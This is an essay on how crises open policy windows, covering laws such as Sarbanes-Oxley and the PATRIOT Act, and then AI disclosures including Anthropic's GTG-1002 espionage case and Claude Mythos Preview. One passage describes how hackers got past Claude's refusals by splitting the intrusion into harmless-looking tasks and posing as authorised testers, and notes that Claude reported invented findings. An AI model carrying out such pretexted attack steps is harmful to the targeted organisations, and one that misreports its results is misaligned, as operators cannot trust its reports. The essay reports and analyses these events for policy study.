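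Section 213, on delayed-notice or "sneak and peek" searches, fits much less well. Officers who search a house normally tell the owner, at the latest by leaving a copy of the warrant. Section 213 lets a judge postpone that notice if, for instance, giving it might lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence. Some federal appeal courts had allowed such delays since the 1980s. In 2000, a bill against methamphetamine would have written the delays into statute, but Congress dropped the provision after objections to secret searches. Section 213, which Congress passed the next year, applies to every federal crime.

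The public had to wait years to see how the government used this power. Congress did not require annual counts until it renewed the Act, so the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* begins with the year to September 2007. A chart in The Guardian's *The majority of ‘Sneak & Peak’ searches were for drug-related offenses* (2021) shows that drug cases accounted for more than 75 per cent of the searches in fiscal 2011, and terrorism for less than 1 per cent. Privacy SOS's *Feds overwhelmingly use sneak and peeks in drug cases* summarises a later official count of over 11,000 requests, of which 51 concerned terrorism.

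These counts include requests to extend an earlier delay, so 11,000 requests represent fewer than 11,000 searches. One search in a terrorism case may also matter more than hundreds in drug cases. The figures leave out intelligence warrants, which investigators pursuing foreign terrorists can use and which usually require no notice at all. Section 213 therefore looks less necessary as a response to the attacks, because the investigators who most needed secrecy could already get it through those warrants.

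No rule barred investigators from using the section against drug dealers. Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* quotes an account of an October 2003 letter in which the Justice Department acknowledged using it in nonviolent cases unrelated to terrorism. Some of the drug searches might have happened anyway under the earlier court rulings. But Congress enacted this power in a terrorism law after refusing to put it in a drug bill, and investigators then used it mostly in drug cases.

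### Sarbanes-Oxley and the recycled mandates

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts, which its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. The Senate had not yet acted when a second huge fraud, at the telecommunications company WorldCom, came to light that summer. With share prices falling and an election approaching, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks. Its main provision created a new regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Act also set rules for corporate governance, which had mostly been left to state law.

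Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examined four of these governance rules, or mandates. She argues that policy entrepreneurs used Enron's collapse to sell proposals they already had, and that research available at the time suggested the mandates would do little good. Her evidence differs from one to the next:

| Mandate | Origin | Research she reviewed |
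|---|---|---|
| Only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees the audit | Older: stock exchanges had required this since 1999, with exceptions | 10 of 16 studies found no benefit from complete independence, and one had inconsistent results |
| Auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit | Older: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sought a full ban and settled for a partial one in 2000 | 19 of 25 studies gave no support for a ban, including three in which consulting improved audits |
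| Companies may not lend money to their executives | New: a witness suggested disclosing loans, and senators turned this into a ban | One study found that loans modestly increased executives' shareholdings, as intended |
| Chief executives must certify the accounts | Mostly new: President Bush proposed it in March 2002, though executives already had to sign annual reports | Two studies of share-price reactions |

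Judging by these dates, "recycled" fits two of the four mandates well. The loan ban was closer to an improvisation, since senators adopted it on the floor without debate, in place of the disclosure rule the committee had drafted.

The consulting ban is the strongest example for Romano's argument. Arthur Levitt had sought it for years as chairman of the SEC, and members of Congress who had sided with the accountants against him switched after Enron. The ban's supporters reasoned that consulting fees make a client more valuable to its auditor, who then overlooks dubious accounting, and that a ban removes the temptation. The evidence that the fees had this effect on auditors was poor. An expert panel had reviewed 126 audits, including 37 where the auditor also sold consulting other than tax work, and found none that the consulting had harmed. Yet of 63 witnesses at 17 congressional hearings,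 only five mentioned any data on the question, and legislators did not follow up on the studies that contradicted the case for the ban.

Independent directors were an awkward remedy for Enron. Roderick Hills, a former SEC chairman, wanted independent nominating committees to choose audit committee members, but he also told the House that Enron had had an independent nominating committee.

Romano's counts make a large average benefit unlikely, but the mandates might still help. Many of the studies looked for indirect signs of manipulated earnings at ordinary companies, and a rule might prevent a rare fraud on Enron's scale without changing the average much. Romano judged whether each mandate would improve companies in general, setting aside how it related to Enron's failure, so her finding is more about effectiveness than about fit with the crisis. Her clearest example of poor fit is a separate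 campaign-finance bill that had stalled. Congress passed it in 2002 with Enron as an argument for it, although the company's political donations had nothing to do with its collapse.

### What ten years of research added

Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and judged the Act less harshly. They reject Romano's complaint that it moved company law from the states to Washington. They say the Act did little directly to change state law, apart from its rules on audit committees and a ban on loans that they call relatively toothless.

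Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, meaning its procedures for preventing theft and false accounts, and requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. This was the Act's most expensive part. One survey put the average first-year cost for the thousand largest companies at $5.9 million. Small companies paid less, but in a survey that Romano cites, their expected costs were about fifteen times as high in proportion to revenue. Costs then fell by between 15 and 40 per cent in the second year, and by about another quarter after the oversight board relaxed its requirements in 2007. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for companies worth less than $75 million, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010.

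The benefits are harder to measure. The share of companies whose auditors found serious weaknesses in their controls fell from 16.9 per cent in 2005 to 2.4 per cent in 2010, and auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Act. But the Act applied to almost every large listed company at once, so researchers had no similar group to compare them with. Stock exchanges also changed their rules in the same period, and investors had just been badly frightened. The $75 million threshold allows a cleaner test, because companies just above and just below it are much alike. Those just above it had more cautious accounts, but their audit fees rose by 86 per cent, and these results may not hold for a company a hundred times larger.

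Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides look at different parts of the law. Romano's best evidence is about the consulting ban and audit committees, while the best evidence for the Act's benefits is about section 404 and the new regulator. Coates and Srinivasan agree with her that researchers have found scant evidence that consulting did harm. They add that the ban has made the question harder to study, because hardly any companies now buy the services. They are more favourable about the audit committee rules, since most of the research they cite links greater independence to better accounts. Most of that research shows only an association, though, and well-run companies may choose more independent directors.

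Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, grants that Congress drafted the Act unevenly and without the usual scrutiny, but thinks corporate governance improved anyway. It is still unknown whether the Act as a whole was worth its cost. Studies of how share prices moved as it went through Congress reached opposite conclusions, and Coates and Srinivasan call the research on its net effect inconclusive.

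### Dangerous dogs and conflict minerals

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a well-known example of hasty legislation. After newspapers reported several savage attacks, the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, singled out the American pit bull terrier, though he accepted that irresponsible owners were to blame for many attacks. The government took its bill through the House of Commons in one day, according to the article *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2024).

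The Act had two main parts with different histories. The government had already consulted in June 1990 on a new offence of letting a dog be dangerously out of control (Hansard 1990). This offence became part of the Act and addresses dangerous dogs of any breed. The ban on pit bulls and a few other types was more sudden. Less than three weeks before Baker's statement, another minister had told Parliament that breed-based import controls would be easy to evade by cross-breeding (Hansard 1991).

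*Pavlovian innovation, pet solutions and economizing on rationality* (Hood and Lodge, 2005) lists three possible explanations for such laws in its title. Politicians may react by reflex to public alarm, adopt a "pet solution" that somebody already favoured, or take a sensible shortcut when they have little time. In Britain, the dates suggest that the out-of-control offence, which was the older and better part, was a pet solution and that the breed ban was closer to a reflex.

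The ban has had poor reviews. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018) noted that yearly deaths had continued to rise after 1991 and hospital admissions for dog attacks had risen 81 per cent since 2005. These figures cover attacks by every breed and do not show what would have happened without the ban. *Responses to the issue of status dogs* (Harding, 2022) cites earlier work by Lodge and Hood that found police enforcement patchy, which is another reason the results are weak evidence about the ban itself. *Striking the balance* (Spark, 2023) points out that Hood did not think the Act was the universal failure people often describe.

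The rule on conflict minerals is a clearer case. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis of 2008. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge extended Romano's criticism of Sarbanes-Oxley to the act's rules on company boards (Davis 2015). But Section 1502 of the act concerns mining in central Africa. It requires listed companies to report whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. Senators had introduced a bill on minerals from the Congo in May 2008, months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

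Tracing Congolese tin would not make an American bank safer. That does not make section 1502 bad policy, and it may be less misleading than a measure with a doubtful link to the event. Hardly anybody could mistake section 1502 for protection against another banking crisis, but an investor might well think the consulting ban had dealt with the cause of the Enron scandal.

### Why the oil law turned out better

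All of these laws contained old proposals, so age does not explain why the Oil Pollution Act did better than the others. One difference is that people agreed on what had gone wrong. A single-hulled ship had hit a reef, and the existing funds could not cover the damage. In a Greenwire retrospective on the Act, Mulkern describes Democrats, Republicans, industry and environmental groups as united on the need for a law. There was no such agreement about Enron. A former chief accountant of the SEC told senators that the accounting rules themselves were at fault, and submitted articles that cast doubt on the value of independent audit committees. No senator took up the point. In the case of the dogs, the Home Secretary himself named careless owners as a cause, which a ban on certain breeds would not remove.

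Earlier debate also helped the oil bill, but only because it led the sponsors to change the bill. Over 14 years they raised the liability limits, tried several designs for the fund, and considered unlimited liability for cleanup costs before rejecting it as uninsurable. The consulting ban and delayed-notice searches had also been debated before, but their advocates had not got what they wanted. The crisis let them win without answering the objections. How long an old proposal has been discussed therefore matters less than whether its supporters dealt with the criticism.

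Lawmakers had 17 months to scrutinize the oil law, 45 days for the PATRIOT Act and, in the House of Commons, one day for the dogs bill. More time does not guarantee better scrutiny. Congress had more than seven months between Enron's bankruptcy and the final vote on Sarbanes-Oxley, but the Senate committee heard 39 witnesses, none of them from business groups, and held no hearings on a bill. The House committee held two hearings on drafts and got more focused answers, and its process produced neither the independent audit committee rule nor the loan ban.

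These conditions explain past cases better than they predict new ones, because they are drawn from only a few laws, all of them famous. One condition can also partly make up for the lack of another. A government that has to act before anyone agrees on the cause can still arrange to correct its mistakes, and Romano recommends periodic review for any law passed in an emergency. Section 404 could be corrected because Congress had left the details to a regulator, which could loosen the rules once companies had shown what they cost. Congress wrote the $75 million limit for offshore platforms into the statute itself, and it was still there when the Deepwater Horizon exploded twenty years later.

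## How a laboratory's announcement differs from a disaster

After the Exxon Valdez hit a reef, reporters filmed the oil and scientists measured it, so the public didn't have to rely on the account of Exxon, which had not wanted the spill to happen. By contrast, the public usually learns about a dangerous AI capability from the company that built it. That company chooses when to announce the capability and how much evidence to release. It also sells the product and often has a view on what Congress should do next. These differences affect which proposals people can attach to the news, as they did in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude models for espionage.

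### The espionage campaign of 2025

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), released on 13 November. In mid-September the company had detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it named GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. In the ten days after detecting the group, Anthropic banned its accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

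The hackers chose a target, and their software split the job into small tasks for separate copies of Claude, which scanned the network, looked for a flaw, wrote code to exploit it, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data by its value to a spy. Claude did not refuse because each task looked harmless by itself and the hackers posed as employees of a security firm running authorised tests. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, such as to approve the move from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

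The techniques were familiar, and most of the tools were free and already used by security testers. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the hackers had to check its claims. The attack differed from earlier ones in how little labour it required. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, later told Congress that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team.

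A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its public summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

### Harm that can mean almost anything

Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that reveal a danger without causing harm. GTG-1002 had done some harm, but most of the alarm was about what better models would let other attackers do. Harm of that kind is hard to specify, so many more proposals can be presented as ways to prevent it than as ways to prevent an oil spill.

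The House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on 17 December at which Graham testified. The transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows how far the subject could stretch. These are some of the measures that members and witnesses raised:

| Proposal | Before the disclosure | Connection to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the law that protects companies when they share information on cyber threats | In force since 2015 and about to lapse | Close: other companies could spot and block the same attackers sooner |
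| Write government testing of AI models into law | Anthropic had asked Congress to invest in such testing in June 2025 | Indirect: a test reveals an ability, and somebody must then build safeguards |
| Move federal networks to encryption that quantum computers cannot break | An industry coalition had urged this in October 2025 | Weak: the hackers used stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws |
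| Welcome more skilled immigrants | A long-running dispute | Weak: at best, more and better defenders in some years' time |

Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, had already made the request for testing in testimony to another House committee three months before the company detected the campaign. The request is reasonable, but the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement, and that had not stopped GTG-1002. Members also brought up chip exports to China, staff cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency, a bill on workers' skills and the electricity that data centres use.

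The witnesses and the House Homeland Security Committee both linked these subjects. The committee had chosen to cover AI, quantum computing and cloud services in one hearing, and it cited Anthropic's disclosure in its letter inviting the head of Quantum XChange, which sells protection against quantum code-breaking. Asking about a subject at a hearing is not the same as proposing a bill, and several of these subjects got only a minute or two. But almost everything on the list was older than the disclosure, and the information-sharing law, which fits best, was the oldest text.

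Birkland also expects the harm to fall on a definable place or community. Alaskan fishermen could tell Congress what the oil had cost them and whether a compensation fund would help. Anthropic had not named any victims of GTG-1002, so none testified, and members could decide for themselves where the harm lay. Troy Carter of Louisiana talked about his state's refineries and pipelines. Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island called the campaign an attack "against our country". Graham had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, some of which may well be American, though he did not say so.

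### Who knows first, and who picks the date

The news was sudden for the public, but Anthropic had known for about two months, and its ten-day investigation explains only part of that delay. Nobody can choose when an earthquake happens, whereas a company with a policy aim could delay a disclosure until a useful bill comes up and have its proposal ready. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but outsiders can't rule it out, so anyone who dislikes the company's politics can easily allege it.

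Suddenness also affects blame. DeLeo and colleagues note that when an event seems unforeseeable, those responsible can attribute it to chance. A developer that has warned about a danger for years has no such excuse. In its account of the campaign, Anthropic asked why it keeps releasing models that hackers can misuse, and answered that defenders need the same abilities. People will look for ways to get AI to defenders if they accept that answer, or to restrict the models if they don't.

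In Birkland's definition, officials and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Here the authorities knew in September and the public in November. A head start can let officials warn likely targets before other attackers copy the method. It can also give them time to work out a suitable response, which Kingdon thought governments seldom have once a policy window opens. But some of the coupling then happens in private. CyberScoop reported on a closed briefing that Anthropic gave members of Congress in 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview. According to one person who attended, members of both parties concentrated on keeping America's lead in AI, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". Computing power may be important, but it is a different issue from repairing the software flaws that Mythos can find, and the public has no transcript from which to judge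 how the discussion turned to it.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

A disaster leaves wreckage that independent investigators can examine. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* describes how little Anthropic's disclosure gave security specialists to work with. Reports on hacking groups normally include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file signatures, so that other organisations can search their own networks for the same intruders. Anthropic published none, and did not name the tools the hackers had used. One consultant called the result "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic could have shared more, since a month earlier the security firm Volexity had published details of this kind in a report on another AI-using group with suspected links to China.

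The attribution to China drew similar complaints. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had no evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. One commentator gave Claude the document and asked whether it contained any proof of Chinese state involvement, and Claude's answer was that it did not.

In December, Graham gave the committee some evidence linking the hackers to China. He said they had hidden behind a sophisticated network, chosen targets that matched known Chinese interests, worked Chinese office hours with a lunch break, and taken Chinese national holidays off. This evidence is useful but circumstantial, since a careful impostor could keep the same hours. He also said that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. Defenders outside that group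 still had no indicators to search for.

The missing evidence drew the policy debate towards whether the campaign had happened as described and away from what to do about it. It also made officials dependent on Anthropic for information. When the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to ask the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, it took nearly all its facts about the campaign from Anthropic's account.

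This dependence makes it hard to test an "if only" claim. Magaziner suggested at the hearing that a request to find weaknesses in a network should raise an instant flag, but security staff routinely make such requests for good reasons. To judge whether the flag would help, Congress would need to know how many innocent users it would catch for each spy, and only the developers have those figures.

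### The charge of regulatory capture

Soon after the disclosure, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, demanded that Congress make AI regulation a national priority. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* quotes him as writing, "This is going to destroy us - sooner than we think." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He argued that Anthropic was frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Meta had released several such models, which anyone can download and run.

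Regulatory capture usually means that an agency serves the industry it oversees, but in this dispute it means that a company promotes rules that will hurt its competitors more than itself. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already made the same charge. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that in a post on 14 October Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was answering a post in which Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". News stories later treated the two charges as one, but Sacks made his a month before the public heard about GTG-1002.

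LeCun had made his charge even earlier. In October 2023, he accused Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, as Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported. Critics of a disclosure, like advocates of new laws, often use arguments they developed before it.

Anthropic's main reply also predates the espionage disclosure. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". On 21 October, Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company was built on speaking honestly about both risks and benefits, and he stressed how much it agreed with the administration. He added that the effects of AI should be a matter of "policy over politics", a line quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with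 Trump policies* (2025). According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, saying that Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow.

For regulatory capture to work, the warning has to alarm legislators, they have to pass costly rules, and those rules have to burden rivals more than Anthropic. The disclosure did alarm legislators, but costly rules are harder to find. The document recommended better safeguards, detection and information sharing between companies, but no new law. By the time of the December hearing, President Trump had signed an order against state AI rules that he considered burdensome. In June 2026, CyberScoop reported, the government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, an outcome a company would not seek from regulatory capture. None of this disproves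 the motive, since Anthropic could have sought regulatory capture and failed.

Whether the rules would hurt rivals depends on the rule. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) notes that Anthropic had endorsed a major AI bill in California. That law, SB 53, applies most of its requirements only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would do little to hold back start-ups. LeCun's worry about open models is better founded. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could catch the hackers because they had to use its systems. Nobody can monitor a model that a hacker has downloaded, so the campaign is a real argument against releasing very capable models openly, and that argument also favours companies like Anthropic. Its merit depends on whether the danger outweighs the benefits of open release, which include scrutiny by outsiders and less power for a few large firms.

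### Marketing, or better than silence

Disclosures like this one are arguably partly advertising. Anthropic described a model that could do most of the work of a team of skilled hackers, and advised security teams to try AI for their own defence. It added that its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. Anthropic sells Claude to security companies, and a customer could easily conclude that only Claude can protect them from attackers who use Claude. The numbers in the document were also much more useful to headline writers than to network administrators.

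The announcement was odd advertising, because Anthropic admitted that spies had used its product for up to two weeks before the company noticed, that they had got past its safeguards with a simple cover story, and that Claude invented results. Warnings can also damage the whole industry. Fortune reports a separate complaint that Amodei's warnings had fed public hostility to AI and opposition to data centres.

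If Anthropic had kept quiet, the affected organisations might still have received private warnings, but everyone else would have gone on assuming that an attack on this scale needed a large team, and Congress would not have known to ask about it. According to CyberScoop, the House committee commended Anthropic for coming forward. That matters because no other developer has to follow its example. Fewer companies will report misuse if doing so brings a hearing and an accusation of fear-mongering that they could have avoided by keeping quiet.

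A disclosure can help both the public and the company's sales team, and a self-interested warning can be true. A legislator who learns of the company's motive still doesn't know whether hackers will do this again. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes another group that automated its operations with AI, this time against Ukrainian and European targets, and links it to a Russian espionage group that others had already documented publicly. The most reasonable complaint about the 2025 disclosure is therefore that outsiders could check so little of it, and the company could have answered much of that complaint by publishing more.

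### What research on AI announcements has found

Alarming AI events used to have little influence in Washington. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. Officials overwhelmingly cited events and statistics about economic benefits and competition with other countries, and paid minimal attention to those that raised social or ethical concerns. They proposed research funding, access to data and a bigger technical workforce. Advocates of a bigger workforce were still looking for a problem to attach it to at the December 2025 hearing.

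Unlike a disaster, ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 was planned. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a focusing event that OpenAI staged, as Apple stages its product launches. The study covers 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users in 117 countries posted in the two months after the launch. The researchers estimated users' skills from the occupations in their profiles and classified each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT.

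People in jobs that rely on programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion early and to be positive. Those whose jobs rely on writing, which ChatGPT might replace, joined later and were more sceptical. Users in more individualistic countries also joined earlier but were more negative, although the researchers had expected them to be more positive. The discussion grew more critical over time, mainly because newcomers were more sceptical, while the early enthusiasts mostly kept their views.

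Kingdon's politics stream includes the national mood, and this result suggests that the mood after an announcement is easy to misread. An official who sees opinion souring may think that people have changed their minds, when in fact a different group has joined the discussion. However, the result concerns a product launch rather than a warning, and Twitter users in 2022 were not representative of any country. It is unknown whether reactions to a capability disclosure follow the same order.

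In March 2023 Britain proposed a light, "pro-innovation" approach that left AI to existing regulators. By November it was hosting an international summit on AI safety and had announced an institute to test frontier models. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a sense of crisis, although no disaster had happened. After companies released several prominent models, people described AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung concludes that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a form of power in its own right, which can reduce the harm from that technology or make it worse.

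The British case supports the idea that a description of a danger can change policy much as an event can. But Britain is only one country, and there is no way to know what its government would have done in 2023 without the alarm. It wanted Britain to lead in AI and might have held a summit anyway.

### Whether repeated alarms lose force

Birkland's remaining condition is that the event be relatively rare, but capability disclosures are becoming routine. Anthropic had reported an earlier case of AI-assisted hacking in August 2025, and in November it promised to keep publishing such reports regularly.

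*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) suggests that events in general may have lost some of their power. It argues that the flood of information, falsehood and political division during COVID-19 has left people paying less attention to the next crisis and to the stories advocates tell about it. To test this, the study used Google Trends to measure how much people searched over a year for each of 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Interest was significantly lower for the hurricanes during and after the pandemic than for the earlier ones.

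Six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes vary greatly in where they land and how many people they kill. The timing fits the explanation, but it would fit others too, such as people getting their news from places other than Google. The study also tests whether one huge crisis dulls attention to later events of a different kind. The worry about AI is more that attention will fade after many warnings of the same kind without the visible harm a hurricane causes.

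However, DeLeo and colleagues cite work by O'Donovan, which found that policy windows tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates rather than after a single event. They also do not sharply distinguish a focusing event from a run of bad statistics, because indicators that build up quickly can push a problem onto the agenda much as a shock does. On that view, each new report of AI-assisted hacking adds to the pressure even if fewer people read it.

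Both could be right if the public tires of warnings sooner than officials do. Specialists in government read threat reports whether or not the public is searching for them, and a steady series lets them compare one report with another. Federal officials, at least, had not lost interest by April 2026, when they met bank executives to discuss Claude Mythos Preview.

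## The federal response to Claude Mythos Preview, April to August 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Most of the order deals with the danger Anthropic had described. Meanwhile, officials were also deciding case by case who could use Mythos, and those decisions had much less to do with repairing software.

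### What Anthropic disclosed and what it held back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had in a few weeks found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three projects had fixed these flaws before the announcement.

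Anthropic also published scores on security benchmarks such as CyberGym, where Mythos did substantially better than the company's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic gave technical details, and in some cases the method of attack, only for flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash of the flaw's description, which is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once a developer fixes the flaw and Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that description on 7 April.

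This was better evidence than Anthropic had offered in November 2025, when its account of the espionage campaign gave security specialists almost nothing to check. But a hash can't show how serious a flaw is, and in April outsiders still had to take the figure of "thousands" on trust.

Before any official had acted, Anthropic had begun a response that suited the danger: Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source software groups. The participants would look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and fix them before attackers got a comparable model, which Anthropic expected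 to happen soon.

Anthropic's suggestions in the Mythos announcement were mostly practical, about matters such as how researchers report flaws and how companies distribute updates. But Anthropic also used the announcement to begin linking Mythos to an older cause. It wrote that the model's capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, which was close to what Amodei had been saying in 2025.

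### The bank meeting and the limits on access

The government's first visible response came the same day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, and many were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

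A warning of this kind takes little effort and suits the threat, because a bank that expects more attacks can install updates faster and watch its networks more closely. None of Anthropic's examples directly concerned a financial company, but in one test Mythos had broken a browser's security so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The meeting probably also affected the later executive order. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, suggest that Bessent's large role after Mythos may explain why the order put the Treasury in charge of a programme to repair software, a job that would more naturally go to a cybersecurity agency.

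Hassett also said in the television interview that Anthropic had agreed to hold Mythos back until officials "have figured everything out". Anthropic had described the restriction as its own decision, which would last until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. The accounts are compatible, but they differ on who would decide when to widen access. Within three weeks, that question was in dispute.

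The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration was trying to remove the company's products from federal use, but officials still wanted Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks about using it within the government. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Amodei attended a White House meeting on 17 April, which both sides described warmly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the end of April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation.

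At about the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to roughly 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and computing capacity as the reasons. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that some officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

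Restricting access reduces the number of places where a careless employee could leak the model or a thief could steal it, but also the number where engineers could use it to fix flaws. Outsiders cannot judge whether this restriction reduced the danger overall without knowing which software the 70 companies maintain and how well they guard their systems, and officials published no assessment of either.

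The decision looks much like the precautionary ad hoc response that Hemesath and Wenzelburger describe. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, calls it "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and that OpenAI's access programme was less restricted than Glasswing. Yet the government did not examine that programme's growth in the same way. If Mythos was held back because of its hacking ability, much the same reason applied to GPT-5.5. The worry about computing power could explain the difference, but it has little to do with security.

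### Testing agreements older than Mythos

On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before release and study them afterwards. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

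The arrangement predates Mythos, although the timing of the new agreements suggests a response to it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement attributes the new terms to instructions from the Commerce Secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and doesn't mention Mythos. Mythos may have led the other companies to sign sooner, but the announcement is no evidence of that.

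In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). Those requirements have not returned, contrary to the common claim that Mythos made Trump bring back the testing he had abolished. Voluntary testing had never stopped, and in 2026 the administration extended it to more companies and then built on it in the June order. The administration's attitude changed more than its testing policy. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

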